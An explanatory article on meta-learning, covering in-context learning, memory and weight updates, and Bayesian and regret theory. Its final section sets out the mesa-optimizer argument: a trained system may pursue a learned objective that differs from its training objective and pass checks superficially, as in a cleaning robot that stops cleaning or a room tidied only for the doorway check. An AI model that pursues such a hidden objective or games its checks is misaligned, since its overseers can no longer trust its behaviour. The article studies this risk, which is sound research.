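# Learning to Learn: How Trained AI Systems Can Keep Improving After Training

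## What learning to learn means, and where a trained system can store what it learns

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a kind of machine learning in which a system trains on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Ordinary training produces a system that can do the tasks it trained on, whereas meta-learning aims to produce one that can learn an unfamiliar task after training has ended, from a few examples or tries. Computer scientists have worked on the idea since the 1980s. Interest revived after 2020, when large language models (networks that train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) turned out to do something similar, although nobody had designed them to.

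*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model called Qwen3.5-9B did a series of 21 chores in a simulated suite of apps. One chore was to move holiday photos into the right city's folder according to the month of each picture. At first the model often stopped to read the apps' documentation, but it gradually came to read almost none, and its attempts got shorter. It succeeded 78.2% of the time over the whole series, against 57.7% for the same model meeting every chore fresh. Nobody retrained the model between chores. Instead, the experimenters' software placed records of earlier successful attempts in front of each new chore, and the model used them. The success rates count only attempts made before any practice on that same chore, so the improvement came from what the chores had in common.

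The model is compared with a fresh copy of itself, rather than chore ten with chore one, because chore ten might simply be easier. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's *gain* as its score on a problem with its earlier experience, minus its score on the same problem without it. Gain can be negative, so having past experience in the input does not by itself make a model better. *EvaLearn* (2025) gave nine models of early 2025 sequences of seven related problems, with feedback on each answer. Five models did better than when they solved every problem without earlier experience, and four did worse. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 54.3% to 64.8%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 55.7% to 46.4%.

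### The two loops

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its *activations* are the temporary values it computes while processing a particular input. Researchers call the weights frozen once they no longer change. *In-context learning* is getting better at a task from material in the current input (the context) while the weights stay frozen, as happened with the chores.

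That ability comes from a slower learning process, the *outer loop*, which shapes the system during training, usually by changing its weights. The *inner loop* is the fast learning that the trained system then does on one new task. A *task* here is a group of problems with its own regularities for the learner to discover, such as the conventions of one database. The *task distribution* is the range of tasks the outer loop trains on and how often each occurs.

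*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the arrangement for a recurrent network, which carries a state forward from step to step. The outer loop trains the network with rewards on a broad range of problems that each require learning. Over time, the weights come to implement a learning procedure that runs in the activations, so it keeps working after the weights are frozen. This learned procedure need not resemble the one that trained the weights. Some networks trained this way adjust their own learning rate as they go, though nobody programmed them to.

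Both loops fit into one formula:

$$\phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\Big[\,L_T\big(A_{\phi}(D_T)\big)\Big]$$

$T$ is a task drawn from the task distribution $p(T)$, and $D_T$ is the system's experience with that task (examples, attempts, feedback). $A_\phi$ is the inner loop, which takes this experience and returns an adapted system. $L_T$ is the loss, which measures how badly the adapted system does on fresh problems from the same task. The outer loop searches for the parameters $\phi$ that minimise the average loss after adaptation.

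Suppose every task is a straight line, $y=ax+b$, with its own $a$ and $b$. The experience is five points near the line, and the loss is the squared error on a sixth. Storing a particular line in $\phi$ doesn't help, because the next task has a different one. The average loss falls only if $\phi$ makes the system good at working out a line from five points. Without the inner step, this becomes ordinary training, $\min_\phi \mathbb{E}[L_T(\phi)]$, which can at best find a single compromise line that fits no task well.

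The formula leaves open what the inner loop changes. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) gives a single algorithm that covers inner loops acting on a network's weights and those acting on its memory state. In MAML, a method from 2017, $\phi$ is a set of starting weights, and the inner loop is a few steps of ordinary training from there. For in-context learning, $\phi$ is all the network's weights, and adapting means running the network with $D_T$ in its input. Kirsch calls such a network a learning algorithm only if its predictions improve as the set of examples grows.

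A model from October 2026 meets that condition well. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network of 300 million weights on data that contained no human language. Each training sequence was a stream of bytes from a new, small random program, made of a few dozen connected nodes with randomly drawn update rules. Memorising these artificial "languages" therefore didn't help, and the network had to infer each one from the bytes so far. It approximates an ideal Bayes-optimal learner, which weighs every possible program by how well it explains the evidence.

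The network then processed Wikipedia text in six languages with its weights frozen. At the first byte, its loss was eight bits, equivalent to random guessing. After a million bytes, the loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. On the binary digits of π it learned nothing, and its loss stayed at one bit per digit. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their program generator by how well the resulting network transferred to natural language, so real text influenced the task distribution even though it was never in the training data.

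### From hand-built to emergent meta-learning

The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) traces the subject to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis. Schmidhuber proposed networks that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them, with an evolutionary algorithm as the outer loop. Around 1990, Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and colleagues treated the learning rule itself as something with adjustable parameters. Proposals to run the outer loop by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce the error, appeared in 1991, and further work followed in 2001. Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt edited the volume *Learning to Learn* in 1998. The survey credits Thrun and colleagues with a clearer definition of the term and some initial theory, and *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) credits them with giving the field a solid foundation.

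Much of the later work was designed by hand. Researchers picked one component of learning, such as the starting weights or the rule for updating them, let an outer loop tune it, and left the other components unchanged. The recurrent networks of 2001 and 2016 needed less design because researchers fed in the feedback along with the observations, and training found the learning procedure. In both approaches, people still had to choose the tasks.

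In 2020 GPT-3, trained to predict the next word, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, even though no engineer had written a list of tasks for it to learn from. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) argues that this is still meta-learning, and that learning from worked examples is only a small part of what such models learn to do with context. On that reading, the training text supplied the task distribution, and the inner loop emerged as a by-product of next-word prediction.

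Since then, some researchers have returned to training this ability deliberately, now starting from a language model. *MetaExp* (2026) tests whether a single training stage can make a model better at writing down, revising and reusing skills from its own experience. During evaluation, the weights stay fixed and the model starts with no experience of the benchmarks.

### A disagreement about the word "learning"

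Authors differ on whether a model with frozen weights learns anything. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) calls language models "largely static" after deployment and compares them to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and can follow the present moment but form no new long-term memories. *Memento-Skills* (2026) likewise calls a frozen model stateless and unable to learn from its own deployment, and argues that all adaptation must therefore come through the input.

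By contrast, *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* counts even following an instruction or taking on a role as in-context learning. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) go further in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, treating prompting a model and adjusting its parameters as the same operation. They argue that in both cases a context $c$ leads to adapted parameters $\theta(c)$, which the model then uses to make its prediction. Their proof of exact equivalence covers only linear prediction with squared loss and fixed features, a much simpler setting than a working language model. Kirsch also regards the difference between weights and activations as largely semantic.

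People who count in-context learning as learning and people who don't barely disagree about the facts. Behrouz and colleagues grant that it lets a model adapt quickly, but object that nothing the model learns this way remains afterwards. Someone who counts it as learning can accept that. Most of the disagreement disappears if writers specify each time where the new learning is stored and how long it lasts.

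### Three places to keep what a system learns

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI agents improve through work experience, has a compact notation for this:

$$(\theta_{n+1},\,s_{n+1})=U_n(\theta_n,\,s_n,\,e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for whatever the system keeps outside its weights, and $e$ for the latest experience. $U$ is the procedure that uses $e$ to update the system. With frozen weights, $\theta_{n+1}=\theta_n$ and only $s$ can change. We can divide $s$ into the current input and storage, since only storage can persist after a session ends.

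New information in a system's **activations and context** takes effect immediately, without training. The space is limited, so when it filled up, Mirtaheri and colleagues had to choose between discarding the oldest records and refusing new ones. When the session ends, the activations are lost, and so is the context unless a program saves it.

**Persistent memory** consists of notes, files or other stored records that a system can read in later sessions. The program around the model saves and loads these records. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues call this program the *harness* in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A stored note affects a frozen model only when the harness puts it back into the context. The chores experiment used both persistent memory and the context, because its records were kept in a store between chores and affected the model only when they were in the context.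 If the store were deleted, the model would be back where it was at the first chore.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) measured how much such a store can add. With the better of two kinds of memory, a frozen Mistral Large model succeeded 2.6 times as often as without memory, a rise of about eleven percentage points from a low base. However, keeping a record of past work does not always preserve the skill. After solving a problem once, the model solved it again on the next trial 65% of the time with that memory, and 88% of the time with the other kind, which produced fewer successes overall. Another model can also read a store, and the experiment included trials in which each model worked from the other's.

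**Weights.** A change to the weights takes up no room in the context and outlasts the session. It also takes computation and can do damage. *Continual Learning Exam* recounts 1989 research showing that successive updates to shared weights could overwrite what a network had learned before, an effect now known as catastrophic forgetting. *Online learning* means continually updating a system's weights, its store or both with data it meets in use. *Test-time training* means changing some of the weights while the system handles a task, using data from that task.

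Mirtaheri and colleagues compared storing the same experience in the context and in the weights, using four series of tasks with 109 tasks in total. The frozen model succeeded 28.8% of the time without any experience and 49.4% with records in its context. Without records, reward-based training of the weights brought the success rate to 37.0%, while a different training rule lowered it to 27.1%. Combining records with reward-based training gave 51.6%. Three of the series had only 21 or 22 tasks, which probably favours the context, since weight updates need time to accumulate. On the longest series, 44 repairs to faulty database queries, the two methods scored about the same, with 32.7% for the context and 33.1% for the weights.

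Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Learning for Robots* that where a system stores something and how long it keeps it are separate choices, and they warn against equating context with "temporary" and weights with "permanent". An operator can discard a weight change as soon as the task is over, and can keep a text file for years. To find out where an improvement is stored, Huang and colleagues suggest removing one thing at a time and checking whether the improvement disappears.

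| Place | What changes | What survives the end of a session | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and context | The current input and the values the network computes from it | Nothing, unless the harness saves it | Clear the context |
| Persistent memory | Notes, files and records outside the network | The records, with the network as it was before | Block access to the records |
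| Weights | Some or all of the network's own numbers | The change, unless the operator undoes it | Restore the old weights |

### Three senses of "keeps improving"

The claim that a system keeps improving after training can mean three quite different things.

It can mean improvement *within one episode*, which may be large but is lost when the system resets. The network that read Wikipedia is an example. Its predictions were still getting better after hundreds of thousands of bytes, but with a fresh context it again predicts no better than chance, at eight bits per byte.

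Learning to learn can also mean improvement that *accumulates across episodes*. This requires either persistent memory or changed weights, which survive the reset between episodes. In the running example in Asawa and colleagues, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names and prices that are sometimes in cents and sometimes in dollars. If the agent retains what it finds, it needs fewer and fewer trial queries. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns. The agent then has to notice that some of its stored knowledge is wrong, so having more stored experience doesn't guarantee a better score.

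The most ambitious meaning is that the system gets better at learning, so that it masters each new task faster than the last. Kirsch describes learning as reward increasing over time, and learning to learn as that increase speeding up. In the notation of *Continual Learning Exam*, adding facts to $s$ leaves the update procedure $U$ unchanged, but revising how the system draws or checks lessons changes $U$. *Continual Learning Exam* reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for changes to $U$ that the system retains.

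In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3 could get better at learning. They showed it five "machines" one after another, each a different straight line with some noise, and gave it five points from each. The model's error fell from point to point within a machine and also from one machine to the next, so by the fifth machine it learned more from the same number of points.

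The improvement was mainly in GPT-3's expectations. The model began with a strong leaning toward rising lines, but the experimenters had picked mostly falling ones. After two machines, the guesses it made before seeing any data from the next one already sloped downward. This could be called better learning, or just knowledge about the lines these experimenters tend to use. The two are hard to separate because learning is fast largely when the learner knows what to expect. In a second experiment, with pairs of slot machines, the model's strategy changed too. It exploited the better machine more consistently, which is closer to a change in the learning procedure. All these changes happened within one prompt and were lost when it ended, so even an improvement in learning can be temporary.

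Most meta-trained systems get better at learning during training, in the outer loop, and this improvement stops when their weights are frozen. If its context is cleared between languages, the Wikipedia-reading network doesn't learn its sixth language any faster after reading the other five.

### Training objective and learned objective

Improvement is relative to some measure, and two measures are easy to confuse. The *training objective*, sometimes called the base objective, is the score by which the outer loop selects the system. In the formula, it is the average of $L_T$. The *learned objective*, or mesa-objective, is the criterion that a trained system itself uses to choose its outputs. A system may have none, since a network can produce good outputs without comparing alternatives. A trained system that does search for outputs scoring high on a learned objective is called a *mesa-optimizer*.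 For example, suppose parents pay a child for a tidy room and check by looking in from the doorway. The training objective is passing that check. The child may come to aim at a tidy room, or at a floor that looks clear from the door, with the toys under the bed. Both aims earn the same money, so the parents cannot tell from the payments which one the child has learned. If the payments stop and the child keeps practising, the child gets better at whichever aim it learned.

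## What mathematics says about how far a learned learner can improve

Two kinds of theorem describe how much a system can gain from experience. Bayesian results compare a system that an outer loop has trained over many tasks with the best possible learner for those tasks. Regret bounds cover a system that keeps adjusting its parameters as data arrive, and compare it with the best fixed parameters it could have used throughout. In both cases the system improves at a slowing rate, but the two kinds of theorem have very different implications for a task unlike anything in training.

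### Why prediction over many tasks leads to Bayes

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training pushes a network with memory towards Bayesian inference. *Meta-learned models of cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter version of the explanation, based on a theorem Aitchison proved in 1975.

The network starts each training episode with an empty memory. The training program draws a task $\tau$ from the task distribution $p(\tau)$, without showing the network which one, and generates a series of observations from it. Before each observation $x$, the network outputs a probability distribution $q(x\mid c)$, where $c$ is everything it has seen in the episode. Its penalty is the log loss, $-\ln q(x\mid c)$, which is small if the network gave $x$ a high probability.

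Many different tasks can produce the same history $c$. Among all the training episodes that begin with $c$, the share that came from task $\tau$ is $p(\tau\mid c)$, the probability of that task given the evidence. The next observation in those episodes therefore follows the distribution

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_{\tau}p(x\mid \tau,c)\,p(\tau\mid c)$$

Statisticians call this the *posterior predictive distribution*. It averages the forecasts for all the tasks, weighting each task by how well it fits the evidence and how common it was to begin with. Nobody has to code Bayes' rule into the network or even write down $p(\tau)$, because the way the program draws episodes already builds the rule into the data.

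Adding and subtracting $\ln p(x\mid c)$ splits the network's average loss after history $c$ in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(x\mid c)\big]=H\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the next observation is and does not depend on the network's weights. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_x p\ln(p/q)$, is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals the posterior predictive distribution. Training can reduce only this divergence, so the loss is lowest when the network predicts exactly as a Bayesian would with the task distribution as the prior.

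The entropy comes from noise in the task and ignorance about which task it is. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (Joo and Klabjan, 2025) divides the loss into noise, the ideal learner's remaining ignorance, and the network's shortfall from the ideal learner. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) makes a similar division for squared error. More training reduces the shortfall, and more experience with the task reduces the ignorance. Neither can substitute for the other, so even a perfectly trained network needs more experience to lower its loss, and it cannot lower the loss below the level set by noise.

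### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose every task is a coin, and its probability of heads, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the probability of each possible bias is proportional to $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}$, and the ideal forecast of heads is

$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta}=\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

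Before any flips, the forecast is one half. After eight heads in ten flips, it is $9/12=0.75$, slightly below the observed 0.8, because a coin with a more moderate bias could easily have produced that many heads by chance. The forecast is also the learner's best estimate of the coin's bias. After $n$ flips, its mean squared error, averaged over all coins, is $1/(6(n+2))$.

| Flips seen | Mean squared error in the estimated bias | Extra log loss on the next flip from not knowing the bias (nats) |
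|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.005 |

The first ten flips remove five sixths of the squared error, and the next ninety remove most of the remaining sixth. Even someone who knew each coin's bias would have an average log loss of 0.5 nats per flip, because the flips are random. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on this problem in episodes of ten flips. The ideal learner needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen, so heads-then-tails should leave it in the same state as tails-then-heads. When they plotted the network's memory states, the states formed nearly the same grid of head and tail counts as the ideal learner's.

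### How close trained networks come

In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Rabinowitz (2019) compared the order in which networks learn the strong and weak components of a linear relation. An ordinary network learning one relation by gradient descent took about nine times as long to learn a component fifty times weaker. A recurrent network that had already trained on many such relations took only 1.05 times as long, and it needed roughly a thousandth as many examples overall. Exact Bayesian inference also learns all the components together, so the trained network had come to learn like a Bayesian, although gradient descent had set its weights. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) later tested this match more directly.

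Trained networks match the ideal learner less closely when higher accuracy is required. Joo and Klabjan trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fit noisy curves of unknown complexity. For modest accuracy, the transformers needed at most about 10% more examples than the ideal learner, but for the highest accuracy they needed about 45% more. Their predictions stopped getting closer to the ideal learner's after a few examples.

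In the coin example, a constant shortfall matters more as the target error gets smaller. A network whose squared error is always 0.001 above the ideal learner's would need 40 flips to get its error down to 0.005, where the ideal learner needs 32. To reach 0.002 it would need 165 flips, compared with 82 for the ideal learner, and it could never get below 0.001.

Joo and Klabjan conclude that this inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning, but their proof assumes that the shortfall never drops below some fixed level, as they had observed in their own transformers. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that a simplified transformer's shortfall shrinks with more and longer training episodes. Both can be right, since a given frozen network may have a lasting shortfall that better training could have made smaller.

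Language models are a harder case, because nobody trained them on coins with uniformly distributed biases, so there is no reason to expect them to have that prior. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models often start with a skewed expectation but update it broadly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed 100 flips, one per turn, to seven open models from 2024 with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' forecasts stayed too close to one half, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. A different prior could explain some of this, but not why the smaller models sometimes gave visibly different forecasts when the same flips arrived in a single prompt, because the evidence was identical. This discrepancy was smaller in the larger models.

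### A coin from outside the training set

Now suppose the training coins had only two biases, 0.3 and 0.7, in equal numbers. The ideal learner for these coins has an easy job. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount, so it identifies the coin exponentially fast. Its total loss from ignorance is also limited. The learner's forecast always includes the true task $\tau^*$ with at least its prior weight, so for any sequence of observations

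$$p(x_{1:n})\;\ge\;p(\tau^*)\,p(x_{1:n}\mid\tau^*)$$

Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total extra loss over its lifetime, compared with someone who knew the task, is at most $-\ln p(\tau^*)$. In this example, the bound is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, however many flips follow.

Then someone hands the learner a coin with bias 0.95. Its prior weight is zero, so the bound is infinite. After nine heads and one tail the odds in favour of 0.7 are already about 880 to 1, and the learner settles on 0.7, the closer of the two biases it knows. From then on its average extra loss per flip is

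$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.7}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.3}\approx 0.20\text{ nats}$$

This extra loss per flip never shrinks, and it doubles the loss that the coin's randomness alone would cause. If 95 of the first 100 flips are heads, the two-bias learner has lost about 20.7 nats more than someone who knew the bias. A learner trained on uniformly distributed biases would have lost 2.9 nats more. Further flips only make the two-bias learner more certain that the bias is 0.7. With a fair coin, it never settles, because heads and tails keep shifting the odds. It swings between near-certainty that the bias is 0.3 and near-certainty that it is 0.7.

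A task can be new without being outside the training distribution in this sense. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, point out that a learner trained on uniformly distributed biases can handle a particular bias it never saw. It has trouble with tasks that require behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture. Even a tiny prior weight on a task is much better than none. If the weight is one in a million, the learner's extra loss on that task is at most 14 nats in total, which is what the two-bias learner loses on the 0.95 coin in about 70 flips. A very broad training distribution therefore protects against unusual tasks while adding little loss, provided that the network learns to be ideal across all of it.

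Rabinowitz's experiments show that a network can do worse or better than the ideal Bayesian learner it approximates when tasks fall outside its training distribution. One network, trained only on curves made of waves at three frequencies, didn't fit waves at other frequencies at all, much as the theory predicts. On linear relations, networks failed to learn the full size of unusually strong components, even though their training distribution gave every size some weight and an exact Bayesian would have learned it. But others trained on a fixed range of strengths did just as well on components weaker than any in that range, where a strict Bayesian would have failed.

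Genewein and colleagues also tested whether material in the context can overcome the limits of a prior. They trained small networks on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tried to adapt them to a new situation where the coin had bias 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. They kept the weights fixed and searched for the best prefix to put before the flips, even allowing prefixes made of arbitrary numbers that no real sequence of flips could produce. Such a prefix could make a network ideal for a single coin of bias 0.2, but no prefix made it ideal for the pair. Evidence turns a uniform prior into a belief with one peak, but the two possible biases require a belief with two. Retraining all the weights worked, as did adjusting a small set of them in the transformer. These results suggest that new information in the context mostly selects among possibilities learned in training, while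 changing the weights can add others.

It is unclear how much this restricts a large language model, because its training distribution is known only implicitly and it can carry out quite complex procedures in its context. Genewein and colleagues study the extreme case of an idealised predictor whose prior covers every computable process. They show that for any computable target, some prompt can steer the predictor towards it. The prompt may have to be extremely long, and whether a short one would do is an open problem.

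### Where no-free-lunch theorems apply

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Macready developed in the 1990s, show that if every possible problem counts equally, all learning algorithms have the same average score. In that sense, even a very broad training distribution cannot produce a learner that is good at everything. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that in the version for learning from examples, the score covers only cases outside the training examples, so memorising those examples does not raise it.

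For example, suppose all 2,048 possible sequences of eleven coin flips are equally likely. Only two begin with ten heads, one ending in a head and the other in a tail, so the first ten flips don't help forecast the eleventh. The learner with the uniform prior over *biases* gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/11 instead of 1/1,024, and after seeing them it forecasts another head with probability 11/12. Everything it gains from experience comes from assuming that one bias governs all the flips.

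Meta-learning gets such assumptions from training tasks instead of from a human designer, but the learner still depends on them. The same theorem would apply to the outer loop if every possible task distribution counted equally, but in practice they don't. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that one algorithm can be better than another on the tasks people care about, though the theorems don't show how to find the better one.

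Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, go further and argue that the no free lunch theorems are a poor reason to expect each field to need its own specialised learner. The theorems average uniformly over all possible problems, and almost all of these are patternless, whereas real data tend to have short descriptions, which neural networks favour. They also show that networks designed for images can compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. This is a good reply to the claim that the theorems make general learners impossible. However, a short description isn't always enough for a network to learn a pattern. A short program can print the binary digits of π, but the network that learned to predict Wikipedia from its context learned nothing about them.

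### Regret: a guarantee without a task distribution

Online learning theory does without a task distribution altogether. In each round $t$ the learner picks a setting $w_t$ from a bounded set, and the world then reveals a loss function $f_t$, which may be anything convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips to get stuck in). An opponent may even choose the losses to hurt the learner, although, as *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) says, the "adversary" may equally be an ordinary random process. The learner's *regret* after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus that of the best fixed setting in hindsight:

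$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(w_t)-\min_{u}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(u)$$

Online gradient descent, which Zinkevich analysed in 2003, moves the setting a small step $\eta$ in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss: $w_{t+1}=\Pi(w_t-\eta g_t)$. Here $g_t$ is the slope of $f_t$ at $w_t$, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point if it has left the set. The proof, which *Risk-aware linear bandits with convex loss* (2022) reproduces from a textbook by Hazan, follows the learner's distance from any fixed competitor $u$. Moving back into the set cannot increase that distance, so

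$$\|w_{t+1}-u\|^2\le\|w_t-u\|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(w_t-u)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2$$

Because $f_t$ is convex, the loss in that round exceeds the competitor's by at most $g_t\cdot(w_t-u)$. Solving the inequality for this quantity and adding up all the rounds cancels every distance except the first and last. If the set has diameter $D$ and no slope is steeper than $G$, what remains is

$$R_T\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}$$

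The first term grows as the steps get smaller and the second as they get larger. The best compromise, $\eta=D/(G\sqrt{T})$, gives $R_T\le DG\sqrt{T}$. Total regret can keep growing, but the *average* regret per round is at most $DG/\sqrt{T}$. With $D$ and $G$ both set to 1, this bound is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. According to *A Linearly Convergent Conditional Gradient Algorithm* (2013), no method can improve on the square-root rate for convex losses in general. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a certain amount everywhere, regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$.

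Squared error on coin flips is a loss of this kind. With steps of $1/(2t)$, online gradient descent forecasts the fraction of heads so far. On the coin of bias 0.95, where the two-bias Bayesian learner failed, this forecast approaches 0.95 because it isn't restricted to a list of biases. But it makes no use of earlier coins, so it learns more slowly on a coin of bias 0.7. Within a couple of dozen flips, the two-bias learner assigns nearly all its probability to 0.7, while the running average is still typically off by about 0.1.

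A learner can also have low regret and still forecast poorly, since the best fixed setting may itself be poor. Suppose 100 heads come up, then 100 tails. The best constant forecast is 0.5, with a total squared error of 50. The running average, starting from 0.5, has a total error of about 50.6, so its regret is only about 0.6. Yet after 100 tails in a row it still gives heads a probability of one half. *An Efficient Interior-Point Method for Online Convex Optimization* (2023) gives a stronger guarantee, with regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ over every stretch of rounds. A learner that meets this standard has to adjust its forecasts if the run of tails is long enough.

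### Assumptions and gaps

The Bayesian result assumes that the new task has some weight in the training distribution, that the network can represent the ideal predictor, and that training finds it. Regret bounds require none of these assumptions, but they require convex losses. A deep network's loss is not a convex function of its weights, so the square-root bound doesn't cover a language model that keeps training on data from its use.

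Neither result covers how much a learner loses when its memory is too small. Coin flips require unusually little memory, because two counts summarise any number of them. Ortega and colleagues point out that in the worst case, where no two histories are interchangeable, the number of cases to distinguish grows exponentially with the length of the history. As for imperfect training, Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees the outer loop will find the ideal predictor, and rely on the observation that it often comes close.

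Both derivations also leave out exploration, because they assume the learner sees the outcome whatever it does. A gambler with two slot machines sees a payout only from the machine they play, so a learner could forecast that machine's payouts perfectly and never discover that the other one pays more. Ortega and colleagues describe how an outer loop can in principle train the best exploration strategy for a given task distribution. This is harder than training prediction because the best actions are not available as training examples, so the outer loop has to discover them while the system is still learning what to infer from their results.

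The standard Bayesian argument also assumes that the task distribution stays the same. A network can learn to handle change if its training tasks contain similar changes, and Genewein and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks learned to detect when the data began coming from a different source. Changes of a new kind raise the same problem as the 0.95 coin.

Continuing to train the weights would help with that, but it can also start an unplanned second round of meta-learning. Ortega and colleagues consider a system with limited memory that trains continually on one endless stream of data. Because it has finitely many memory states, it must return to at least one of them repeatedly. Each stretch of data between two such returns works like a separate training episode with a fresh task, so the updates train the system to learn within a stretch. Ortega and colleagues warn that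 the designers, who did not choose these tasks, cannot easily control what the system learns to learn.

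## The argument that a system can keep getting better at a learned objective

The theorems above take the measure of success for granted. They describe how fast a learner's loss can fall, and it is always the loss that the outer loop used. But a trained system that chooses actions might choose them by some other standard. Its later learning could then make it better by that standard while its score on the training objective stays flat or drops. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out the best-known version of this argument and introduced the word "mesa-optimizer". In steps, it runs as follows:

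1. The outer loop selects a system by how well its outputs score on the training objective.
2. The selected system may itself search among possible outputs, using a criterion that came out of training and that nobody specified.
3. Once training ends, the system's outputs depend on that criterion and no longer on the training objective.
4. Therefore, whatever the system learns later will serve that criterion.

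Hubinger and colleagues state the first three steps outright. They illustrate the fourth with an imaginary cleaning robot whose criterion is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot mistakenly believes the dirt it cleans up is destroyed, so it cleans well and scores well in training. If it later gets a more accurate picture of the world, it stops cleaning, which makes it better by its own criterion but worse by the one its designers used.

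They write the relationship between the two objectives like this:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the system's policy, its way of choosing actions. The outer loop scores the policy by the training objective, $O_{\text{base}}$, so the learned objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, affects the score only through the policy it leads to. Two learned objectives that produce the same behaviour in training therefore get the same score. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and training rewards the light. A system that maximises button presses and a system that maximises light will both press as often as they can. The ten-second delay before the reward shows that the light is what counts,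 but the outer loop scores only behaviour, so it does not favour either system.

A stand-in objective can even have the advantage of needing less computation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see a reason to avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain is much simpler, and it led to nearly the same behaviour in the conditions where humans evolved.

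Step 1 describes ordinary practice, and step 3 is close to true by definition for a system with frozen weights. The doubtful claims are that training produces search with its own criterion, and that later learning must then make the system better at meeting that criterion.

### How this differs from meta-learning

*Meta* is Greek for above, and *mesa* is used in this coinage to mean below. Hubinger and colleagues describe meta-learning as a setup where learning is the assigned task and an extra process above the ordinary training procedure improves it. Mesa-optimization can happen on any task, such as finding a way out of mazes, when training produces a system that happens to solve the task by running its own search.

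Meta-learning and mesa-optimization can each occur without the other. The small network that learned to forecast coin flips is a product of meta-learning, but it only has to track how many heads and tails have come up and doesn't weigh options against a goal. A maze-solving network that searched through routes on every run but retained nothing about any maze would be a mesa-optimizer that doesn't learn. The argument above concerns systems that both learn and optimize, such as one that gradually maps a maze and uses the map to search for the quickest route to a target.

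Hubinger and colleagues thought the existing research closest to producing such systems was work on recurrent networks that were trained with rewards and could then handle new problems without retraining. They also pointed out that nobody had a general, precise definition of an optimizer, which made it hard to tell whether a given network was one.

### A model of when search at run time pays

Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to explain why an outer loop would produce a system that does its own searching, when it could simply train in good habits. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of strategies still under consideration. Fifty bits of optimization therefore pick out one strategy in about a quadrillion.

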